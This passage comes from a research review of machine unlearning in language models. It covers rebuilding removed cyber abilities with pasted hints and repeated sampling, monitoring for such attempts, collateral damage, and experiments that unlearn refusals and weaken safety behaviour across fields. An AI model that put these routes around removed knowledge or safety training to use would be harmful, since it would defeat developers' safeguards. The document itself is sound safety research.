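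The comparison can't show that the model rebuilt hacking from ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which means that the company continued training an existing model. K3 could already do some hacking. Whatever it had learned from cyber material was in the weights when the further training began, and better general training may have made that knowledge more usable. Filters also miss some material, and general coding data contains many explanations of bugs and how to fix them. To separate these possibilities, Moonshot would have to train a model from the beginning without the cyber material and compare it with one that had the material throughout. Maier (2026) also notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report.

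Outside testing has since confirmed that a lot of ability remains. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the published model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model is the first with open weights to match Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Moonshot may still have met its own standard. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

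### Does it help to make rebuilding harder?

A defender of unlearning can accept all of this and still argue that rebuilding an ability takes work. If an attacker has to supply missing pieces and fail many times, fewer people will manage it, and a company that hosts the model will have more chances to notice the attempts.

The algorithm experiment gives some idea of how much extra work repeated sampling takes. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 86.7% of the problems for Bellman–Ford, another route-finding algorithm, so a user needed about 1.2 trials per success. After unlearning, the rate was 22.7%, or about 4.4 trials per success. Even an algorithm with no successes in 128 trials could have a true rate of up to about 2.3%, or one success in about 43 trials, since a higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Needing more trials is a minor obstacle for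 software, which a computer can test, but a serious one in chemistry or biology.

Attackers can also reuse each other's work. Once someone has written a step-by-step description that gets the model past the gap, anyone can paste it into a prompt. In the experiment, such descriptions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 30.1% to 72.5%, so most of the effort of rebuilding may fall on the first person to do it.

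Attempts to rebuild a removed ability can be caught only if someone monitors how the model is used. A company that hosts a model can look for users who paste in hazardous instructions or try the same task dozens of times, and a detailed hint may be easier to recognise than a short question. Someone who asks for each part separately is harder to catch, because the developer kept that knowledge for its harmless uses. No one can monitor an attacker who runs published weights on a private computer, and AISI points out that a released model can't be recalled.

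For open models, the benefit may therefore be mostly a delay. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at offensive cyber tasks, and its later results suggest that the gap has stayed about the same. Defenders can use that time to fix their software. It's unclear from AISI's tests whether Moonshot's filtering lengthened the delay, because AISI tested only the version that Moonshot released.

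## Why does removal damage what was meant to stay?

A developer may deliberately delete supporting facts so that a model can't deduce the target. But unlearning also causes collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or ability that the developer wanted to keep. For example, when Li and colleagues used RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge, the model also lost much of its knowledge of ordinary virology. A single step of gradient ascent is enough to explain how this happens.

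### What one step does to the rest

Write $\mathbf{g}_f$ for the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $\mathbf{g}_r$ for the gradient of the loss on the retain set. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ adds $\eta\,\mathbf{g}_f$ to the weights. When the weights change slightly, any loss changes by about the dot product of its own gradient with that change, so

$$\Delta L_f\approx \eta\,\mathbf{g}_f\cdot\mathbf{g}_f,\qquad \Delta L_r\approx \eta\,\mathbf{g}_f\cdot\mathbf{g}_r.$$

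The forget loss always rises, as intended. The retained loss rises too whenever the dot product of the two gradients is positive.

Take a model with only two weights, $\mathbf{g}_f=(3,1)$, $\mathbf{g}_r=(1,2)$ and $\eta=0.1$. The forget loss rises by $0.1\times(9+1)=1.0$ and the retained loss by $0.1\times(3+2)=0.5$. An obvious repair is to subtract the part of the forget gradient that points along the retain gradient:

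$$\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{g}_f-k\,\mathbf{g}_r,\qquad k=\frac{\mathbf{g}_r\cdot\mathbf{g}_f}{\mathbf{g}_r\cdot\mathbf{g}_r}.$$

Here $k=5/5=1$, so $\mathbf{p}=(3,1)-(1,2)=(2,-1)$. A step in this direction leaves the retained loss unchanged, but the forget loss now rises by only 0.5. In general, the projected step keeps a fraction $1-\cos^2\varphi$ of the original rise in forget loss, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. This is 19% when $\cos\varphi=0.9$. If the gradients are parallel, as with $(2,4)$ and $(1,2)$, the subtraction leaves zero, and no small step can raise the forget loss without raising the retained loss.

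*MAAT* (2026) uses this projection for language models, but only when the dot product is positive, since otherwise the gradients don't conflict. The idea comes from multi-task learning, where it prevents training on one task from undoing another. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) applies the projection to each module separately, so that a conflict in one module doesn't weaken the forgetting in others.

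The approximation holds only for small steps, so doubling the step along $(2,-1)$ may not restore the lost forgetting without damage. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, therefore fix a maximum step length and work out how much damage a given amount of forgetting must cause. If no step can be longer than the original one, about 0.32, their theorem implies that the forget loss in the example can rise by at most 0.71 without damage, and that a rise of 1.0 causes the full 0.5 of damage. They also prove that, for gradients of fixed length, the smallest possible damage never falls as the dot product grows. A developer can calculate the dot product before unlearning, but it depends on the model as well as the data and may grow during unlearning.

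The gradients may not conflict badly most of the time. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) measured the angle between them while an image classifier was unlearning parts of ImageNet, and reports that they were not highly aligned for most of the process. But some components of a gradient may conflict much more than the gradient as a whole. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) splits the update to a weight matrix into its main directions and argues that, wherever the conflict is strong, any change that improves one objective must worsen the other.

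Projection also protects only what the retain gradient represents. That gradient is usually an average over many examples, and the average loss can stay level while the loss on some examples rises. Suppose $(1,2)$ is the average of two retained facts with gradients $(2,1)$ and $(0,3)$. The "safe" step along $(2,-1)$ raises the loss on the first fact by 0.3 and lowers it on the second by 0.3. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) avoids this for a small batch of retained examples by projecting out all their gradients, not just the average. With only two weights, that would leave no direction to move in. A model with billions of weights has far more directions available, but it has also learned far more than a small batch can cover.

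### Why the gradients overlap

Consider one layer that multiplies its incoming activations by a weight matrix. For a single token, the gradient of that matrix is the product of the activations $\mathbf{a}$ and an error signal $\mathbf{e}$ from the later layers. The layer's contribution to the dot product between a forget token and a retained token is therefore

$$(\mathbf{a}_f\cdot\mathbf{a}_r)\,(\mathbf{e}_f\cdot\mathbf{e}_r).$$

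When two tokens' activations in a layer overlap, a change meant for one token can also affect the other. The layer contributes nothing to this side effect if the activations are perpendicular. This sharing of weights or internal representations between the target and other knowledge is called entanglement.

Some entanglement reflects real connections. A Perl program has loops and variables like a program in any other language, and a paper on a dangerous virus uses the same concepts as a paper on a vaccine. Entanglement also comes from a lack of space. A layer with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but a model represents many more features than that, using directions that partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition. For instance, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart.

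An unlearning step aimed at one topic or entity also shifts another that shares its direction in the model's representations, so removal can affect knowledge that has little to do with the target. This sharing is called superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), crediting Elhage and collaborators, explains that it works if only a few features are active at once and the model can tolerate some interference. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that models can learn to superpose features that rarely occur together. Two topics may therefore share a direction because they are unrelated. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the idea to entities such as people, and counts two as superposed if their representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer.

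### Six models with biology kept apart to different degrees

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, had long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning harder. Earlier tests varied the data or the unlearning method, but Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7% of the text. The retain set was everything else except medicine, chemistry and earth science, which they used only for testing, as "adjacent" topics.

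Wybitul and colleagues controlled the separation during training by letting biology articles change only a small reserved group of weights. One model never trained this way, and the others did so for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. They then averaged the final-layer activations over each of 1,024 sample texts and measured how far the biology texts lay from the others. On three different measures, this distance grew with the share of restricted training, and the largest jump came between 40% and 60%.

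They then ran three unlearning methods on every model, without using any information about the reserved weights. The first was gradient ascent with a retain term, weighted towards tokens the model predicts confidently. The second, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. The third was RMU. Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token had fallen by about a third.

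At that point, the most entangled model had lost roughly four times as much on the retain set as the most separated models under both gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence regularisation it had lost 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. On the adjacent topics, which the methods did nothing to protect, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model as to the most separated ones. RMU showed no clear pattern there, possibly because its damage was too small to rank.

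This is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, because the data and methods were the same for all six models. However, Wybitul and colleagues accept that their training may have changed other properties of the models too. For example, the reserved weights also concentrated biology knowledge in one place, which alone might make it easier to remove. The models are also tiny by current standards.

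### Close neighbours lose most

If damage depends on overlap, it should be worst for knowledge that resembles the target. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved this for linear regression, a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. They compared gradient ascent on one deleted example $\mathbf{x}_f$ with retraining without it. For a retained example $\mathbf{x}_q$, the extra squared error is approximately

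$$c\,(\mathbf{x}_q\cdot\mathbf{x}_f)^2,$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on $\mathbf{x}_q$. Twice the overlap therefore causes four times the damage. The change in the prediction is proportional to the overlap, and the loss squares it. The term that isn't squared almost averages out here, because the errors on the two examples are nearly unrelated.

Their experiments used image classifiers. After a network unlearned the handwritten digit 9, the digits it represented most like a 9 lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. In a harder test, they deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday images, and measured accuracy separately on the couches that should have stayed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

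| Method | All kept images | Kept couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Local teacher | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to similar levels on the couch pictures it was supposed to remove (68.6%) and the ones it was supposed to keep (66.6%). The damage to the kept couches barely affects the overall accuracy on kept pictures, because only about one in 200 of those pictures is a couch. Influence unlearning, which uses a formula to estimate the effect of a deletion, comes within 0.3 points of the retrained model's accuracy on all kept pictures but differs from it by 25 points on the kept couches.

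Training on the retain set afterwards only partly repairs the damage. Dolgova and Stich proved, in a simplified model, that it can restore correct predictions on the retained training examples but not, in general, on new inputs near the forget set. They attribute much of the damage to the wrong labels that these methods teach. A model retrained without the deleted couch images would still recognise almost half of them (47.4%), so teaching random labels for them conflicts with correct predictions on similar images. Dolgova and Stich replaced the random labels with predictions from a "local teacher", a small network trained only on retained images that resemble the deleted ones. This brought accuracy on the retained couches back to 97.4%. A teacher trained on randomly chosen images matched retraining much less closely, with 20.0% accuracy on the deleted couches.

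The same pattern appears in language models. Xu, Qu and colleagues (*What Should LLMs Forget*, 2026) found that the closer a retained example lay to the forget set inside the model, the more the model's answer changed after unlearning. They then sampled the closest examples more often during retain training, a technique they call adaptive neighbourhood sampling. On RWKU, whose targets are famous people, this raised the score on neighbouring knowledge from 61.6 to 67.7 with one training algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another, while forgetting hardly changed.

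Before unlearning, however, the score on neighbouring knowledge was 87.6, so a large loss remained. Part of this loss may be excessive refusal, because the method starts from a model trained to decline questions about the target. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two stages instead. The first makes the model forget the target while protecting less related examples, and the second repairs the closely related ones with a projection step.

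### Forgetting what the model never knew

The methods assume that the model knows what is in the forget set. Someone who asks a company to delete personal details can't see which of them the model has learned, and a developer who collects papers on a dangerous subject is often in the same position. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when the list is wrong. For each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, they took 15 questions and divided them into three groups of five:

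- facts that the model had learned and the request listed
- facts that the model had learned but the request left out
- facts that the request listed but the model had never seen

They ran gradient ascent with and without the unseen facts in the forget set. After 60 steps, the probability of the right answer on the known facts in the forget set was about the same, at 0.29 with the unseen facts and 0.31 without them. On questions about other authors, which the model should still have been able to answer, the probability was 0.41 with the unseen facts and 0.66 without them. Adding facts the model had never known caused almost no extra forgetting but considerably more damage.

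Kim and colleagues trace this to the gradients. The gradients for unseen facts had a much larger dot product with the retain gradient than those for known facts did. They attribute this to the model having no specific memory of an unseen fact for the update to change, so the update changes knowledge that many other answers use. Zhang and colleagues had shown that gradient ascent also doesn't weaken when an answer is already improbable. Kim and colleagues propose questioning the model first and building the forget set from the knowledge its answers reveal.

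Pal and colleagues could remove WMDP's biology knowledge with a twentieth of the forget set, perhaps because its texts are so alike. The omitted facts in TOFU help to explain this result. TOFU's facts are more independent, and forgetting did not spread among them in the same way. The probability of the omitted answers fell to 0.62, hardly lower than the 0.66 for answers about unrelated authors, so what looked like forgetting of the omitted facts was mostly general damage.

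### Several requests in a row

Deletion requests rarely arrive all at once. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the small language model Phi-1.5 by having it forget 20 of TOFU's authors in five batches of four. With NPO and a retain term, a single score for the model's remaining usefulness fell from 0.524 to 0.482, 0.447, 0.381, 0.309 and finally 0.184, so the fifth batch lowered it about three times as much as the first.

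Adding up the damage from each request doesn't account for that growth. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that earlier requests had already lowered the probability of a batch's answers before that batch was unlearned. Full-strength unlearning is then applied to knowledge that is partly gone, which is a milder case of trying to remove knowledge the model never had. Low probabilities make this worse, because the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so it can be large when $p$ is small. As a check, the researchers unlearned each batch separately, starting from the original model and forgetting to a similar degree. This reduced the model's usefulness less than unlearning the same batches in sequence.

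The damage was worse when the requests were closely related. After a Llama 2 model unlearned three Harry Potter books one after another with the same method, it scored zero on both measures of remaining usefulness. Wuerkaixi and colleagues propose a remedy that trains less strongly on partly forgotten material and directs each request towards different weights. With it, Phi-1.5 still scored 0.453 after five requests. A developer who uses a standard method can't assume that a small loss on the first request will stay small on later ones.

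### Removing Perl without harming Bash

Skills are harder to remove cleanly than facts. Proud and Fram tried to remove Qwen3-8B's ability to program in Perl. They ran four programs it wrote for each of 33 problems, and required its success rates in Python and Bash to fall by less than 10 percentage points. Before unlearning, 93.9% of its Perl programs worked.

When RMU edited all 36 layers, Perl performance declined slowly at first, but between steps 367 and 373 the share of working programs fell from 0.455 to 0.114. A developer who tested the model every ten steps could have missed the whole drop. With RepNoise, a method that pushes the representations of the target text towards random noise, all eight runs in one set fell sharply within a single step, and later versions had lost 20–25 points in Bash.

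The loss may be sudden partly because a single wrong token can break a program. If a 200-token program fails whenever any token is wrong, 37% of programs work when each token is right 99.5% of the time, but only 13% work at 99%. A small, steady change in the model can thus cause a steep fall in working programs. That would also make the predicted probability of the target code a poor guide to when to stop unlearning. Proud and Fram found it unreliable, since at similar thresholds the model had lost far less of its working Perl with NPO than with RepNoise.

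The decline was more gradual when fewer layers were edited. Proud and Fram ran RMU five times on each of several sets of layers and looked for a "clean stop", a saved version that had lost at least 56% of its original Perl performance while everything else stayed within the limits. All five runs that edited only layer 6 had one, compared with between none and two of the five for each wider set. They chose layer 6 with hindsight, and the sets differed in more than their size, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of layers was responsible.

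The clean stops also achieved less than the name suggests. A model can pass while keeping over two fifths of its Perl ability, and training on just eight examples restored at least half of what each of the five single-layer models had lost. The broader edits instead removed too much. In a separate test of stopping the all-layer edit during training, three of five runs damaged Bash too much before they reached the Perl target. Proud and Fram then added Bash examples to the retain set, but Bash still failed first in all five new runs. This fits the pattern of damage to close neighbours, since Perl takes much of its syntax from shell languages like Bash.

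### Would it help to aim better?

If collateral damage comes from changing weights that other knowledge depends on, a developer could try to find the target's own weights and change only those. Testing whether a method has found the right weights is hard because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) built models in which these locations were known. They trained two models, with one and seven billion parameters, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three were to be kept.

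Existing methods looked good when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks recovered the details. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. This is good evidence that choosing the right weights matters. However, their experiment was designed so that information about the people to forget and the people to keep was stored in separate weights, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

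In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) looked for the right place to edit ordinary models. They paired each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swapped the activations of one module at a time to see which swaps changed the model's preference for the correct answer. Their method edits a small share of the weights in those modules and projects out the directions that other tasks use. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's general performance. Gradient ascent on all the weights lowered accuracy to 39.8% and kept 87.4% of general performance.

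Their measurements suggest why this worked and why it wasn't perfect. The top fifth of the modules accounted for 47–58% of the effect in the three models tested, so the ability was concentrated but not confined to one place. The directions for hazardous knowledge and for general tasks overlapped by 0.19 to 0.32, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (complete overlap). Increasing the share of weights edited from 1% to 5% lowered WMDP accuracy by only another 2.4 points, while general performance fell by 4.3 points.

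The result is encouraging, but an accuracy of 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, and further training restored the ability, though more slowly than with the other methods. The general performance figure also comes from broad tests such as MMLU, which may be a poor measure of performance on subjects close to the target.

Proud and Fram had less success with four other ways of locating knowledge. One of them lowered accuracy on facts about film directors from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before it damaged neighbouring film facts. Ordinary RMU removed much more, but they did not check its side effects at that level of removal. Another method, PISCES, edits internal features linked to a concept such as Harry Potter. The removed knowledge was harder to recover after PISCES than after RMU, but the same was true of several edits to randomly chosen features, even though those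 had removed less to begin with. Resistance to recovery therefore does not show that PISCES found the right place. Proud and Fram attribute part of the difficulty to ordinary training, which spreads related concepts across shared weights. To the extent that it does, even a perfect search would find few weights used only for the target knowledge.

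## What else changes, and do the usual tests notice?

If ordinary training spreads knowledge across shared weights, unlearning can also damage topics far from the target. Developers usually check for damage with questions about knowledge that should stay, but these cover only what their designer thought of, so losing any other topic wouldn't change the score. An average score can also hide the loss of a topic that is tested. If a model's accuracy in one of MMLU's 57 subjects dropped from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing, the average over subjects would fall by only 0.8 points. This is a reason to list the preservation of unrelated information separately from the preservation of general abilities, as Xu and colleagues do.

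### Searching for what was lost

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) searches for such losses directly. It defines a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

They first tested topics close to the forget set. A language model took keywords from the set and wrote harmless questions around them, so a text about mixing chemicals into a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. To test more distant topics, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions on any subject. The reward was highest when a question was valid and the unlearned model replied with gibberish, with a bonus for varied questions.

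They tested RMU on WMDP's biology texts and three other methods on 50 harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons. LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers, and GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. A judge model scored replies from 1 to 10. The table gives results for the questions built from keywords, alongside scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of written conversation.

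| Method | Keyword questions, mean score | Replies scoring 1 after unlearning | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 |
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 |
| GAKL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
| NPO with retain term | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 |

On the questions from the wider search, 82–99% of replies got the lowest score. But the researchers had kept those questions because the unlearned model failed on them, so the figure shows that distant holes exist but not how common they are. They didn't select the keyword questions this way, so the 32–75% in the table is more informative, although it comes from only 105 questions for RMU and 161 for the other methods.

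MT-Bench scores fell by 10–24% for the three methods other than RMU, so the standard tests did catch some of the damage. MMLU scores may have stayed stable partly because the test only requires choosing a letter. After RMU, the model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and molecular biology, but a model that can't write a coherent answer about a subject may still pick the right option. Some of the knowledge that seems lost may therefore only be suppressed. Scores on another benchmark, TruthfulQA, rose for the same three methods, probably because it served as their retain set.

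Unlearning may also damage a model's ability to give certain forms of answer. In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both images and text. Their tasks called for the same forms of answer as the forget set, such as step-by-step instructions, but on harmless subjects. After RMU, one model lost more than 79% of its answer quality on these tasks, with only modest losses on standard tests. When the researchers filtered common patterns out of the forget loss and trained the model on the forget answers with the content words masked, it kept over 98% of its original quality.

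Adding the discovered questions to training is a less reliable repair. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model on the holes they had found, which raised its score on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5. But the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the forget-set prompts, and a new search found more holes. They also added the discovered questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, three times. Harmful answers stayed at zero, but after each round a new search found questions on which 87–95% of replies got the lowest score.

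Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage from unlearning changes with distance from the target topic. For each of 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, they found the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles and had a language model write multiple-choice questions from them, about 353,000 in total. All eight unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3 did the most damage near the target, and the damage generally shrank with distance. With two of the methods, TAR and a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, accuracy stayed low at every distance. Earlier work had reported minimal losses for the same models on MMLU.

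Accuracy on the closest topics was nevertheless much higher than on the WMDP questions. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular wordings. But the WMDP questions may just be harder, because experts wrote them, while the new ones come from encyclopedia articles. Either way, a model can score low on WMDP and still answer many questions about the surrounding subject correctly.

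Testers can't find every loss by semantic distance alone. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that unlearning some people's personal details also affects other people's details, and that the pattern doesn't follow explicit links such as social networks. A tester who checks only the friends and relatives of the people targeted could therefore miss the damage.

### Unlearning refusals in one field weakens them in others

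Emergent misalignment is a broad shift towards harmful behaviour after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this training made the models misaligned on unrelated questions, while matched control training did not.

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether unlearning can do the same. They removed refusals rather than knowledge, which a company might want if its security staff need a model that answers questions about attacks. They collected prompts from one field, recorded the model's refusals and used NPO to make those refusals less likely, so the forget set contained no harmful answers. They then measured how often the model refused prompts in seven fields.

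Removing refusals to general safety prompts had the widest effects. In the table, "repaired" means the researchers added a retain set of refusals from the other fields, together with harmless examples. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher means more refusals.

| Field | Mistral-7B: original | Unlearned | Repaired | Qwen-7B: original | Unlearned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
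| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 83.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had narrower effects. In Mistral, cybersecurity refusals fell from 67 to 6 and safety refusals from 94 to 64, but refusals in each other field fell by no more than about six points. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals fell from 93 to 10, safety refusals by seven points and sensitive-content refusals by about ten.

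In Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments, retain data restored only some of the lost refusals. Mistral's cybersecurity refusals recovered completely, but its bias refusals regained only 17 of the 57 points they had lost, and Qwen's privacy refusals didn't recover at all. Their conclusion that retain data can "largely, if not fully" restore the lost refusals is therefore too generous. The retain set also came from the same fields as the tests, so it offers no evidence about fields the researchers left out.

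The unlearned models lost much of their safety training, but their MMLU scores fell by at most 1.1 points. The researchers had selected for a small drop by choosing a saved version that had lost less than 3% on five MMLU subjects.

Mushtaq and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of emergent misalignment in Betley's sense. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. Mushtaq and colleagues measured only refusals, and some of the lost refusals were unwanted, since Qwen's score for refusing harmless prompts fell from 51.5 to 10.5. The experiment also doesn't show that removing hazardous knowledge makes a model misaligned.

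The spread roughly matched the overlap between fields inside the model. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to safety prompts, while the direction for safety overlapped with all the other fields. Only two unlearned fields were compared, so this is suggestive at best.

### Harmful answers that disappear together

Unlearning can also spread in a direction that developers want. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, made models unlearn harmful answers to 100 questions and tested them on 100 different ones. They call the result the ripple effect: a model that unlearns instructions for theft may also stop giving instructions for a bomb. (Rinberg and colleagues use the same term for unwanted damage.)

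Their main method combined an NPO-like loss with training on refusals and 1,000 ordinary conversations. With ten hand-written prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to the unseen questions in 67.8% of cases without the defence and 0.8% with it. Training on refusals alone reduced the rate only to 54.3%. The main method also made the harmful answers extremely improbable, raising their perplexity (one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities) from 1.7 to about 589,000.

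The researchers attribute this to similarities among harmful answers. The model represents these answers close together, and they share opening phrases and steps such as using a false identity. A developer aiming for concept removal would welcome the effect, while one aiming for untraining would count it as an error. The effect was weaker where harmful answers have less in common. Persuasive disinformation, for example, can take many forms, and whether a request is harmful sometimes depends on who is asking.

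After unlearning, Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell by only 0.4 points, but its refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose from 4.0% to 29.6%. Another defence, Circuit Breaker, raised the refusal rate only to 5.2%, so this side effect depends on the method. The unlearned model still gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions related to the forgotten material, such as how cash machines work. Ko and colleagues got much worse results with their keyword questions, but the two studies used different methods, retain sets and ways of judging answers.

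### Deleting exposed records exposes others

Side effects can occur even when a developer retrains from scratch. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied attacks that try to tell whether an image was in a classifier's training data. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and used 200,000 trained models to measure how exposed each image was to these attacks. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images and trained new models on the rest.

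When set to wrongly flag one unseen image in 10,000, the attack originally identified 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 less exposed ones. Deleting the more exposed images should therefore have left a rate of about 0.1%. After retraining, the rate was 0.6%, so the deletion had allowed the attack to identify about six times as many of the remaining images as before.

Deleting 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset can't be the reason. The researchers also ruled out measurement noise, duplicate images and a limit on how much the model can memorise. Their experiments suggest that images become outliers when more extreme outliers are removed, so deleting the strangest photograph of a cat makes the next strangest stand out more.

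People who learn that their records are exposed may be the most likely to request deletion, and granting their requests could expose others. Tests of unlearning can easily miss this. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the new models' accuracy was at most two percentage points lower, and a privacy test such as the one in MUSE covers only the forgotten texts. However, the experiment deleted a tenth of the data at once, and those records were chosen because they were exposed, so a few ordinary requests may have a much smaller effect.

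### Would the model still recognise danger?

Barez and colleagues worry that unlearning may stop a model from recognising security holes. The same concern applies to the model's own safeguards, because safe behaviour may depend on some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove.

They don't test this. The experiments on knowledge holes, refusals and the ripple effect don't settle it either, because none measured whether a model could still detect hazards after losing hazardous knowledge. A direct test would give the original and unlearned models the same programs, some with security holes and some with ordinary bugs, and compare how many of each they find. If unlearning reduced only the detection of security holes, that would support the argument.

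Whether a model can still spot danger after unlearning would probably depend on the method. Proud and Fram's refusing models could still recognise most of the correct answers, so a model that suppresses its knowledge may keep this ability. More thorough erasure would put it at greater risk. RMU could cause a different problem, because a model that produces gibberish when it reads hazardous terms would review hazardous text poorly even if it retained the facts.

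### Predicting the damage

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage from unlearning before it was run. They built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten topics, and ran three methods on two models. With gradient ascent on Llama 3.1, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on other topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed much less, falling by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively.

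To compare runs that forget to different degrees, they divide the damage by the amount of forgetting. With $P_f$ for perplexity on the forget set and $P_e$ for perplexity on the texts being checked, the ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\log(P_e^{\text{after}}/P_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(P_f^{\text{after}}/P_f^{\text{before}})}.$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the checked texts were damaged as much as the target. The averages for Llama 3.1 give a $\rho$ of about 0.54 for other topics. Su and colleagues trained standard statistical models to predict $\rho$ from 80 features of the texts, such as their length and how much the two sets differ in meaning. The most informative features were those that compared the two sets.

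On a topic not used to fit the predictors, the best predictor explained 58% to 89% of the variation in $\rho$, depending on the model and unlearning method. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which predictor would be best. For gradient ascent on Qwen2.5, the predictor that did best in cross-validation explained 87% of the variation in that test but only 50% on the new topic, where a simpler predictor explained 75%.

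It is also unclear how well the predictors rank cases by risk. Su and colleagues report rank correlations of up to 0.93 in one place, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama 3.1 in another, apparently under the same procedure. Even at the lower correlations, a predictor could help a developer decide which forget sets to examine first. But it has to be trained on completed unlearning runs, and it only checks texts that someone has chosen, so it can't reveal damage to topics those texts don't cover.

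## How is a behaviour traced to training examples?

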